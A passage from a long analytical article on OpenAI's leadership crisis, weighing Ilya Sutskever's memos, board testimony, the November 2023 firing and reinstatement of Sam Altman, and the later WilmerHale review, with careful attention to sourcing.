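We learn more about Altman from a pitch he made himself. In the summer of 2017, according to the article, he claimed to US intelligence officials that a Chinese "A.G.I. Manhattan Project" was under way, and said OpenAI would need billions in public money to match it. This was a one-country version of Brockman's idea, in which a government would pay to keep a rival from getting there first. It doesn't prove that Altman supported the countries plan, but it makes it more likely that the reasoning behind the plan was familiar to him.

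The episode is much weaker evidence about Altman's honesty. Nobody in these accounts accuses him of lying about the plan, and the plan itself troubled Hedley and the junior researcher. Employees who had taken lower pay to work for a careful nonprofit had reason to feel misled when they heard about it, but Brockman and the other executives, not only Altman, had offered them those terms.

There is also no way to know what Altman would have done if a government had made an offer. OpenAI dropped the plan before it had anything to sell, so he never had to choose between the money and the danger. Klonick and colleagues discussed the plan and his later fundraising in the Gulf states together as national security concerns. Aschenbrenner had made a similar connection in 2024. People who wanted to build data centers in the Gulf argued that those countries would otherwise turn to China, which reminded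 him of the bidding war.

In 2025 OpenAI started a program to help other countries build AI infrastructure, with the United Arab Emirates as the first pilot, Fortune (2025) reported. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, presented it as a way for countries to determine their own future in AI. The program is similar in subject to the 2017 countries plan, but it is a separate project, and OpenAI announced it publicly.

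## Ilya Sutskever's memos to the board

The memos that Ilya Sutskever wrote for OpenAI's independent directors in autumn 2023 are mostly about Altman's honesty. One opens with a list describing a "consistent pattern" in Altman's behavior, and the first item is "Lying," according to Techzine's report on the New Yorker article. Sutskever wrote that the pattern did not create an environment "conducive to the creation of a safe AGI," and he did not think Altman was the right person to be entrusted with humanity's future.

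### Two memos, about seventy pages

The memos run to roughly 70 pages and cover Greg Brockman as well as Altman, according to IBTimes UK. They include personnel documents and messages from Slack, the company's chat program. But on October 1, 2025, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever under oath about a 52-page memo. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that this memo was about Altman and that Sutskever had sent the board a similar one criticizing Brockman, which explains most of the difference in length. If the magazine counted both, the Brockman memo would be about 18 pages long.

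Musk's lawyers did not have that second memo. Sutskever's lawyer told them they had known about it for some time and never requested it. Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, disagreed and said he would take the matter to the court.

Page numbers cited by the lawyers give a rough idea of how Sutskever arranged the Altman memo. The first page summarized the accusations that Altman lied, undermined his executives and pitted them against one another. The second page discussed Altman's departure from Y Combinator. The fourth was in a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB," where Mira is Mira Murati, Jason is the lawyer Jason Kwon, and the DSB is a board that reviewed the safety of new models. "Pitting People Against Each Other" began on about page 13, and "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback" on about page 37.

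Sutskever sent the memo to Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. He kept it from Altman, who he thought would "find a way to make" his discussions with the three directors "disappear." Murati probably saw the memo before he sent it, but nobody else at OpenAI did.

Sutskever had already told the three directors what he thought of Altman, and wanted the board to dismiss him, when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He then collected material to support the conclusion he had already reached. People usually make complaints this way, but it is a poor way to find out whether a complaint is true, because nobody asked Sutskever to look for occasions when Altman had been honest with his colleagues.

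Sources differ on how long Sutskever spent collecting the evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that he spent about a year, while ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) said months. In the deposition, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it, because it was not feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. A year is probably a better estimate of how long he had doubted Altman than of how long he worked on the memos.

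### How the memos came out

Parts of the complaint reached the press long before the memos did. Late in 2023, reporters heard that Sutskever had told other directors that Altman habitually promised the same responsibilities to two executives. When Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, Fortune (2024) cited a New York Times report that the board had relied partly on her criticism to force Altman out.

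Hagey's account followed in The Wall Street Journal on March 28, 2025, as an excerpt from the Altman biography. According to thezvi's summary in *OpenAI #12*, Hagey reported that Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behavior, and that screenshots from Murati's Slack backed up most of them. Much of the substance was therefore public a year before The New Yorker published its investigation.

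The deposition put some of the memo's wording on the record. Sutskever's lawyers designated the transcript "attorneys' eyes only," and one of them said the parties had agreed to return their copies of the memo after three days. But Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence in January 2026, including partial depositions of Sutskever, Murati, Altman, Toner and McCauley. The New Yorker article came out in April, and on May 11 Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had written the memo, according to Fortune (2026).

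The later accounts are more detailed than the early ones but do not independently confirm them, because a small group of people supplied most of the material at every stage.

### One job for two people

The article includes an allegation that Altman offered the same job to two people. Techzine doesn't name them, but the allegation best matches the dispute over whether Sutskever or Jakub Pachocki would lead OpenAI's research. Altman made Pachocki director of research in early fall 2023. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman had promised each man that he could set the direction of research, and the company lost months of productivity because of the confusion. Sutskever's memo described this as "pitting Jakub against Ilya" and said it involved lying.

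OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever what the lie was. He answered that Altman had told him and Pachocki "conflicting things about the way the company would be run." When she asked whether he had seen that as lying, his own lawyer objected that the questions bordered on harassment.

Someone who makes incompatible promises to two people may be lying to at least one of them, or may have been so vague that both heard what they hoped to hear. Altman has said that he runs OpenAI in a "dynamic" way, sometimes giving people leadership roles temporarily and later hiring others for the job. That would explain a reshuffle, but not why two senior researchers each thought they were in charge, unless Altman had neglected to tell one of them that his role was temporary.

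Sutskever was directly involved in this dispute, so he is a better witness to it than to most of what he wrote about. He also lost out when Altman promoted Pachocki. Resentment over the promotion may have made him more determined to remove Altman, but it can't have given him the idea, because he was already considering it by late 2022, well before the promotion. According to thezvi, Sutskever began looking for a way to replace Altman after the conflicting promises. If that is right, Altman must have made those promises well before the promotion too.

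### Executives against one another

Some of the other contradictions were trivial. For example, Altman allegedly told conflicting stories about who should appear in a livestream, a kind of confusion that is common in offices when plans change. Sutskever testified that he wanted to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence," presumably including this one.

Other examples were old. One entry in the memo, headed "Daniela versus Mira," is about Altman setting Daniela Amodei against Murati. Daniela had left OpenAI about three years before Sutskever sent the memo, and he had heard about the episode from Murati.

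In the next entry, Sutskever faulted Altman for "not taking a firm position" when Daniela's brother, Dario Amodei, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever testified that he did not know Amodei's exact conditions, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and Altman should have rejected them outright. Amodei had nearly the opposite complaint, about the pact that let Brockman and Sutskever fire Altman.

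Amodei and Sutskever wanted incompatible things from Altman, and each came to think he could not rely on Altman. This fits Altman's own explanation, that he dislikes conflict, about as well as it fits theirs. But his explanation doesn't excuse much, because a chief executive who avoids an argument by letting both sides believe they have won it has still misled one of them.

Murati's own complaint was more serious. In thezvi's summary of Hagey, she objected that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-on-one meetings with her until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Directors cannot supervise a chief executive whose deputies feel they have to keep quiet, so this outcome is harder to defend than the presence of a witness, which a boss might reasonably want after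 a senior colleague has criticized him. The memo mentions that Diane Yoon was present at meetings between Murati and Altman, but Sutskever did not ask her whether this looked like retaliation, which she could have told him.

Murati has since stood by the general charge, testifying that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

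### GPT-4 Turbo and the company's lawyer

The memo's best-known example concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, abbreviated as DSB in Sutskever's heading, which reviewed models before the companies released them. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that OpenAI's legal department had said Turbo did not need this review. But the company's head lawyer denied ever saying so.

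This matters more than a disagreement about whether the review was necessary. thezvi, who is harshly critical of Altman, thinks skipping it "was not crazy," since Turbo was a variant of a model OpenAI had already released. Murati could have argued with Altman about that as a fellow executive, but it would have been harder for her to dispute the legal department's opinion, so Altman would have ended the discussion by citing it.

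Murati told the story herself in a video deposition that Musk's side played at the trial in May 2026, as Futurism's *Under Oath* reported. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No," according to AI Directory. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) reports that she had checked with Kwon and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing." She then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

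Murati's phrase about the two accounts is milder than the headlines, which say that Altman lied. Lawyers often hedge, and Altman could have heard "probably not required" and passed it on as "not required," but that doesn't fit well with Hagey's version, in which the lawyer denied having said it at all. Kwon knows better than Murati or Sutskever what he told Altman, but he has since served as OpenAI's chief strategy officer, so he would have to contradict his boss to support her.

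Sutskever knew much less about the episode than his heading suggests. He had not talked to Kwon and, when Eddy asked, did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. When she asked whether Altman had supported or opposed the review, Sutskever replied, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," adding that he had thought he knew at the time, through "secondhand knowledge." These are serious gaps in an accusation about safety, but they don't clear Altman, who could have misquoted the lawyer whether or not the review later took place.

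Altman testified at the trial that there had been "misunderstandings," that he was not trying to deceive the board and that he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, ABC7 News reported.

An earlier incident involving the same safety board makes a misunderstanding harder to believe. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's excerpt. This case is in some ways stronger than the Turbo one, because Altman made the claim to the directors themselves and a formal approval ought to leave a record. In both cases, he allegedly made OpenAI's safety obligations look closer to finished than they were.

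### How much came from Murati

Sutskever testified that he got most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots from Murati. They included texts between Altman and Brockman, as well as Murati's written review of Altman. Eddy went through the memo, asking Sutskever where he had learned each thing and whether he had checked it.

| Sutskever's claim | His source | What he did to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported Kwon's opinion about GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Did not speak to Kwon |
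| Y Combinator pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap of OpenAI had told her | Did not speak to Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Did not ask Brockman |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati's feedback | Murati's review of Altman and other material | Did not speak to Yoon |
| Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things | His own dealings with Altman, at least for his side of it | Was there himself |

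Near the start of the memo, Sutskever wrote that Altman "was pushed out from YC for similar behaviors." The claim had passed through two people before it reached him, and Lightcap may have heard it from somebody else. Sutskever's wording is more definite than anything he had learned for himself, and Paul Graham denies that Y Combinator fired Altman. Putting the claim so early would make everything after it look like part of an old habit.

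Relying on one person is a particular problem for an argument built from many small items. Suppose each of ten stories is certain to turn up if Altman is habitually dishonest, but has only a 50 percent chance of turning up if he isn't. If ten unconnected people each tell one, the set is about 1,000 times as likely if he is habitually dishonest as if he isn't (2^10 = 1,024). But if all ten come through one person, and there is a 10 percent chance that this person would have produced ten such stories about any boss, the ratio drops to about 10. An eleventh story from the same person would hardly change it.

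Those numbers only illustrate the problem and don't estimate Murati's reliability. The screenshots also make her much more believable than a colleague relying only on memory, because they preserve what people typed at the time. They can still mislead a reader who doesn't know about the surrounding messages or in-person conversations.

The directors could question Murati directly, so they did not have to rely only on Sutskever's account of what she thought. According to Hagey's account in Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, Sutskever had called Toner and suggested that she talk to Murati instead of explaining his own concerns in full. Murati has told The New Yorker that she shared what she was seeing with the board. But a story that a director heard from Murati and then read in Sutskever's memo still had only one source.

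Murati had her own grievances in 2023, chiefly that Altman and Brockman undercut her, and she now runs a rival AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Neither fact makes her account false, and it is hard to portray her as the leader of a campaign against Altman. She turned against the board after it dismissed him, largely because the directors explained themselves so badly, thezvi writes. They had not told her why they were firing him. Sutskever decided that her examples justified dismissal, while she may have wanted only for Altman to behave better.

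### What Sutskever said about his own method

Sutskever testified, "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." When asked why he had not talked to the people the memo named, he said it didn't occur to him.

Sutskever had suggested in the memo that the directors might want to talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he had listed Peter Welinder as a witness. He did not know whether anyone had contacted McGrew or Ryder, and as far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder about these matters. He did not remember discussing with the other directors whether somebody should. The directors seem to have made little use of these names before they removed Altman, although the three men could have confirmed or contradicted parts of the memo.

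By 2025 Sutskever thought secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but as "an invitation for further investigation." He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this." He regretted how he had gone about making the accusation over GPT-4 Turbo, but he did not say it was wrong. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the matter, he said no.

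Sutskever had financial reasons to go easy on OpenAI. He held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board removed Altman, Heath reported, and by May 2026 he estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News. He also believed that OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers. He still confirmed that the memo's central charge was his honest opinion at the time, which counts in his favor. But he left in 2024 and started a competing AI company, Safe Superintelligence, so he may also benefit if Altman looks bad.

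Sutskever had little contact in 2023 with Toner or McCauley, two of the directors he wrote to. He remembered an article Toner published that October as praising Anthropic, and he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. At one point he supported asking her to leave the board. This makes it less likely that he wrote the memos on behalf of a faction that already wanted Altman gone. It also makes it less surprising that, within days of voting to dismiss Altman, he signed a letter supporting his return.

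Sutskever also came to expect less of anyone who might hold Altman's job. In 2023 he judged Altman unfit to be responsible for AGI. Two years later he told Eddy that whoever ends up in charge of it will most likely be very good at handling power, and that picking that person will be "a lot like choosing between different politicians." He thought it was worth trying to find a saint, but that it would be very hard for one to reach that position.

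## The firing and return of November 2023

By November 2023 Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but he had to wait until the board shrank. OpenAI had once had nine directors, at least five of them loyal to Altman, according to thezvi. Three of Altman's allies then left, and he did not replace them. The four votes against him were a majority of the remaining six directors, but would have been one short on a board of nine.

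thezvi calls this an "epic level of incompetence" on Altman's part, which is fair if he could really have counted on those three. One of them was Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk. Local News Matters (2026) reported from the trial of Musk's lawsuit that Zilis considered Altman a friend but that several incidents during her time on the board had made her worry about his candor. She might have voted either way.

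### From the first talks to the return

Helen Toner says the decision to fire Altman began when Sutskever got in touch to confide his concerns, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). In October 2023 Toner also co-authored a paper on AI safety that made OpenAI look worse than Anthropic. It mentioned criticism of OpenAI over "jailbreaks," ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. Altman asked to speak to her and said the paper worried him because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. By then the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him," Toner recalled in an interview reported by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*.

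The vote and everything after it took six days.

- Thursday, November 16: The directors voted to dismiss Altman and make Mira Murati interim chief executive, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. The vote was 4–0, Piedmont Exedra reported, with Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley in favor.
- Friday, November 17: The board told Altman in a video call and announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board." It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He quit that afternoon, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. Three more people left the same day, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research, as SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted.
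- Saturday and Sunday, November 18 and 19: The directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Murati was meanwhile trying to bring Altman and Brockman back, and on Sunday Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, took over from her as interim chief executive, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.
- Monday, November 20: Microsoft had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee. Nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to quit unless Altman returned, and both Murati and Sutskever signed it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that "surprises are bad" and that he wanted changes in how OpenAI was governed, as reported by Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing*.
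- Tuesday, November 21: The board agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined the board and oversaw an inquiry by an outside law firm into the dismissal.

Sutskever voted to remove Altman and, five days later, to reinstate him. He testified that he changed sides because he feared the turmoil would destroy OpenAI. He called the decision "a Hail Mary" and did not say that he had come to trust Altman again.

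### The directors' other grounds

Toner testified that the directors had "no one single cause" and spoke among themselves of "a pattern of behavior." McCauley said they had "buckets of concerns": Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and what senior executives were telling them. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described a "toxic culture" in which others copied his dishonesty. Much of the support for these broad charges came from Murati and Sutskever. The directors also had several complaints about how Altman had dealt with the board.

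The best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said. Zilis testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," Khaleej Times reported. Zilis has four children with Musk, which is a reason for caution about her testimony, but Toner, who was not Musk's ally, had given the same account two years before the trial.

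The complaint is still weaker than it sounds, because chief executives don't usually ask directors for permission to release a product, and few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to change the company's fortunes. But these directors were supposed to make sure OpenAI developed AI carefully, so they had more reason than most to expect to be told about the release.

Another complaint concerns a test in India. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes Keach Hagey's account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 there without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. thezvi goes further and writes that Altman allowed the test, which would make him partly responsible for the breach and not only for keeping quiet about it. Toner's testimony fits the milder version, in which only Microsoft broke the rule. She said she learned that Microsoft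 had released a version without the safety board's approval, and added, "I was used to the board not being informed about things."

The directors were also surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million investment fund, so OpenAI's own investors would see none of its profits. Altman said that he did not benefit from the fund either, and that the arrangement was temporary and had to do with taxes. Both claims may be true, but the directors reasonably complained that he had not told them, because they could not look for conflicts of interest in an arrangement they didn't know about.

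Altman sometimes disclosed his conflicts of interest. When OpenAI considered a large energy contract with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he and Brockman had a financial interest, both men disclosed that interest to the board and did not vote. Zilis still thought the deal was "super out of left field" because Helion had not shown that it could produce fusion power at scale.

Thezvi considers the accusation about Toner's seat on the board sufficient by itself. After her paper came out, Altman allegedly told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave. According to Hagey, McCauley had not said this. Toner said more generally in 2024 that Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out.

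Altman had a legitimate worry. A director had publicly compared the company unfavorably with a competitor during a federal investigation, and Sutskever himself thought the article was close to inappropriate. Altman could have asked the board to remove her, but inventing a colleague's opinion would be different, because directors can hardly supervise a chief executive together if they cannot believe what he tells them about one another. The evidence that Altman did this is thinner than thezvi's confidence suggests. McCauley knows what she said, but only Altman and Sutskever know what Altman told Sutskever. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever confirms that he discussed Toner's possible departure with Altman, but he does not remember the specifics when OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy asks what they said.

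Most of these complaints were fairly old when the board voted. ChatGPT had launched a year earlier, and Altman had claimed at roughly the same time that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 features when it had approved one. Toner explained the delay by saying that Altman could always come up with an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, until the directors stopped believing him. That is plausible, but the directors also had no majority until Altman's allies left, and Sutskever had not yet approached them. His approach probably did more than any new offense to bring about the vote, because it showed the outside directors that a founder of the company shared their doubts.

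thezvi argues that either the directors had a duty to fire Altman or they are lying about what happened. There is a third possibility, which is that they were honest and partly wrong. They relied heavily on other people's accounts, and Altman may have had good answers to some of them. But even if he had innocent explanations for ChatGPT and the fund, the directors would still have had a strong case if he gave them false information about safety approvals and about McCauley.

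### Why the board gave in

Nobody could overrule the four directors. OpenAI had no shareholders with the power to vote them out, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no seat on the board. The directors could have kept Altman out indefinitely, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees would soon have left.

The directors' biggest mistake was saying so little. OpenAI's announcement said the decision resulted from a "deliberative review process" but gave no example of what Altman had been less than candid about. The directors were hardly more open in private. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from them and thought there might have been some "jealousies," according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Shear, whom the directors had just hired, threatened to resign unless they showed him evidence of wrongdoing. At one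 meeting, Murati and other executives threatened to all quit unless the directors explained the firing or resigned within 30 minutes.

Hagey's explanation, in thezvi's summary, is that the directors were protecting Murati, since publishing the screenshots from her Slack account would have identified her at once. But as thezvi points out, this does not explain why they asked Murati to run the company without giving her their reasons for dismissing Altman. She had reported most of the incidents herself but did not know that they were the reason. Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay and pressed the board for a fuller justification because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart."

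If the directors had confided in Mira Murati before the vote, they would have learned that she did not want Altman removed. They could then have tried to persuade her or chosen someone else. Instead, they made her interim chief executive, and she campaigned against their decision.

The directors had also misjudged the staff. Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way," which is hard to understand since he had worked with them for eight years. He later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors had kept their plans secret because Sutskever feared that Altman would find a way to stop them, and he may have been right. But the secrecy meant that almost nobody outside the boardroom was ready to defend the decision when it became public.

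Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let them sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Buyers were unlikely to pay that much for a company that had lost its chief executive and might lose its researchers, so anyone hoping to sell had a reason to want Altman back. It is impossible to tell how many people signed the letter for this reason, because those who wanted to save the company also had a reason to sign. Some people surely signed because everyone around them had. Sutskever, who had an enormous stake himself, testified that he was not concerned about losing it.

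Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave believable because it gave them all somewhere to go together. The American Bazaar reported that within 24 hours of the firing, Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could employ them. Each employee's choice depended on what the others would do, since quitting alone would mean losing a job and changing nothing, while staying after most colleagues had left would mean working for a nearly empty company. The letter let employees see how many others were ready to go.

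Nadella said that he wanted to "hang on to the band" and keep Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft also had a license to OpenAI's technology, so people who moved there could probably have continued much of their work. "It all just doesn't disappear," Nadella testified. He had made it much easier for OpenAI's employees to defy their directors, without telling the board anything false or breaking any agreement.

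According to Sutskever, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with the company's mission. Toner, one of the directors, replied to the effect that it would be consistent, and Sutskever remembered her putting it even more directly. This was about the worst argument she could have made to executives who were trying to save their company, but it has a basis in the charter's duty to humanity and its merge-and-assist clause. An organization with those commitments could, in principle, do more good by closing than by continuing under the wrong person. Sutskever accepted that she could be right in extreme circumstances, but he thought the answer in November 2023 was "definitely" no.

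thezvi's view is that Altman was willing to burn down OpenAI and the board was not. This makes the two sides' choices sound more alike than they were. Altman could have gone to Microsoft with most of his colleagues and a great deal of computing power. The directors would have kept the name, the charter and whatever staff remained.

### A coup, or a dismissal for cause

McCauley testified that after the firing, she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." She did not hear the calls herself. Even journalists who are critical of Altman have used the word "coup." In the WNYC Studios interview, David Remnick called the firing "the coup attempt," and Farrow repeated the phrase.

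In the fuller version that thezvi attributes to Altman's allies, the plotters were "the safety people," or effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and often worries about AI. Hagey's article opens with the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman at a dinner that such people had taken over OpenAI. Toner's remark about the mission and the talks with Anthropic lend this story some support. By Sutskever's account, the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, and the other directors, Toner most of all, were "a lot more supportive" of it than he was. The board, which had just removed Altman for poor candor, did not tell the staff that it was considering handing the company to his fiercest critics.

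This account does not fit Sutskever well. He started the private talks and wrote the memos, but he had wanted Toner off the board a few weeks earlier, and he was "very unhappy" about the idea of merging with Anthropic. It does not fit D'Angelo well either, since he stayed on the board that took Altman back. The Anthropic talks also began after the firing and lasted only "extremely briefly" before ending over practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. They look more like an attempt to resolve the crisis than the reason for the firing. Toner has denied another popular theory, that a technical advance scared the board into acting.

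Journalists focused on the directors' incompetence. MacLellan (2023) wrote that boards were not supposed to be "massively bungling a CEO's firing." Fortune (2023) concluded after Altman's return that "the money won." Both judgments were reasonable, but they described how the board had failed, and the public knew almost nothing about why it had fired Altman.

Hagey's biography and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* filled much of that gap in 2025. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, read Hagey's account as showing that power struggles were the main cause of the firing. thezvi took the same account as proof that the directors fired Altman for ordinary executive misconduct and that fear of AI played no part.

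Concerns about Altman's honesty overlapped with concerns about safety. According to Nolan, Hao reported that Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI," and that Sutskever did not think Altman should "have the finger on the button." Several of the incidents were about whether Altman had told the truth to people responsible for safety. Even if the directors did not believe the current models were dangerous, they could expect his honesty to matter more as the models improved. McCauley made this point when she testified that "the stakes were going to get a lot higher."

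Farrow and Marantz largely accept that the board fired Altman over concerns about his honesty. Their main addition to the account of the following days is a closer look at how he won over investors. Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman fought his way back partly by going to a number of them, and that the article gets "inside of those rooms." Farrow paraphrased Altman as telling them that the board had fired him over a "vaporous thing." Farrow believes that in making his own case, Altman also spread the broader argument that this kind of concern for safety had no place in a race with so much money at stake.

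Altman may well have believed that the charges lacked substance. Sutskever had deliberately kept the memo from him, and the board's announcement gave him nothing specific to answer. An investor who called both sides that weekend would have heard a confident explanation from Altman and very little from the directors. The board's silence therefore mattered even more than Nadella's complaints suggest, because it left Altman free to describe the case against him.

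The reporters hold the directors responsible for that. Farrow said the old board "did not acquit themselves strategically in many ways" and that there was "not a lot of transparency." He does not think this shows they were wrong about Altman. thezvi agrees with him on both points and adds that those directors have left, while Altman still runs the company.

Many of the participants testified under oath at the 2026 trial. Their testimony mostly confirmed what Hagey had reported from unnamed sources, but some of the main witnesses came across as more ambivalent, above all Murati, who called Altman deceptive but had wanted to keep him. Musk's lawyers played recordings of Toner and McCauley to damage Altman's credibility, so the jury saw passages chosen for that purpose. The jury found for OpenAI and the judge adopted its verdict, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the verdict concerned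 Musk's claims and did not settle whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

### Points still in dispute

Toner and Murati gave different accounts of GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. Toner testified that OpenAI released the model in November 2023 without a review by the joint safety board and that Altman told the directors it did not need one. Murati said she sent it through the safety board after Altman misreported the lawyer's advice. Toner may have meant that the review had not happened by the release, or one of them may be mistaken. The safety board's records should show which explanation is correct.

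Accounts also differ on who approached whom about the proposed Anthropic merger. According to earlier reporting, the board approached Dario Amodei. Sutskever, who learned of the proposal from Toner on a board call, said he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

Hagey wrote that Sutskever had expected employees to cheer at the news of Altman's firing. Sutskever denied this under oath, saying he had expected them to be indifferent. Either way, he badly misjudged their reaction.

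Altman rejects the central charge, and at the trial he criticized how the board handled his removal, ABC7 News reported. His explanation, "misunderstandings," could account for the Startup Fund or a hasty remark about a safety review. It fits the McCauley story less well, because somebody attributed to her an opinion she did not hold, though Sutskever could conceivably have misheard.

People also disagree about what Altman's return shows about the board's power over him. On a podcast after the crisis, Altman said that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work," and called this "its own kind of governance failure." At the trial, his lawyer had him clarify that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and then appointed its successors, according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder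 Musk*. This is correct as a matter of procedure, but the directors rehired him while nearly all the company's employees were threatening to leave.

Altman also helped discuss who should supervise him. GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* describes a text thread from that November in which he, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives considered possible directors. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, answered "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, who used to run Google's cloud business. As a large investor, Microsoft could reasonably have opinions about the board, and Altman had to work with whoever joined it. But Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified that the new directors worried her because they lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced.

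## The outside review that produced no written report

The departing directors demanded an investigation as a condition of giving up their seats, Farrow said in an April 2026 interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*. That task fell to the new directors who worried Rosie Campbell. In a message that OpenAI published on his return, Altman told staff that Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo would oversee "an independent review of recent events."

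The departing directors could hope that the lawyers conducting the outside review, who would have access to the company's files, would confirm what the directors believed. Altman would get the hearing that the directors had never given him.

In the end Taylor and Summers ran the review without D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman. They interviewed several law firms and chose WilmerHale, where Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin led the work. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was about to become the firm's managing partner, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023).

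Farrow described Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman "helped install." Altman's texts with Microsoft's executives support this, since GeekWire reports that he proposed a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo in them. But Altman seems to have accepted Summers as a compromise rather than picked him as a friend. When Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called Summers "so mercurial" and too risky, Altman more or less agreed, wrote "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Even so, Altman had a say in who would supervise an investigation into his own dismissal, which undermines OpenAI's description of the review as independent.

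### What OpenAI announced in March 2024

WilmerHale's review took three months. On March 8, 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, executives and advisers to the old board, and had gone through more than 30,000 documents. The firm's task was to examine the events around Altman's firing and his and Brockman's removal from the board. The lawyers also looked at management and governance problems that people had raised with the old directors, and at others they found themselves.

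They found that the old board fired Altman because of a "breakdown in trust" with him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners. They also found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion," but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal."

WilmerHale faulted the directors for acting in a hurry, without warning important people, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. These criticisms are hard to dispute, because the directors seem to have done little to check the claims in Sutskever's memo. WilmerHale could have interviewed everyone the memo named, but OpenAI did not say whether the firm had done so.

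Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The unanimity is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the board had only three members and two of them had supervised the review. The third, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman, so his endorsement counts in Altman's favor. But D'Angelo had also watched the company nearly collapse after that dismissal, and he may simply not have wanted to risk it again.

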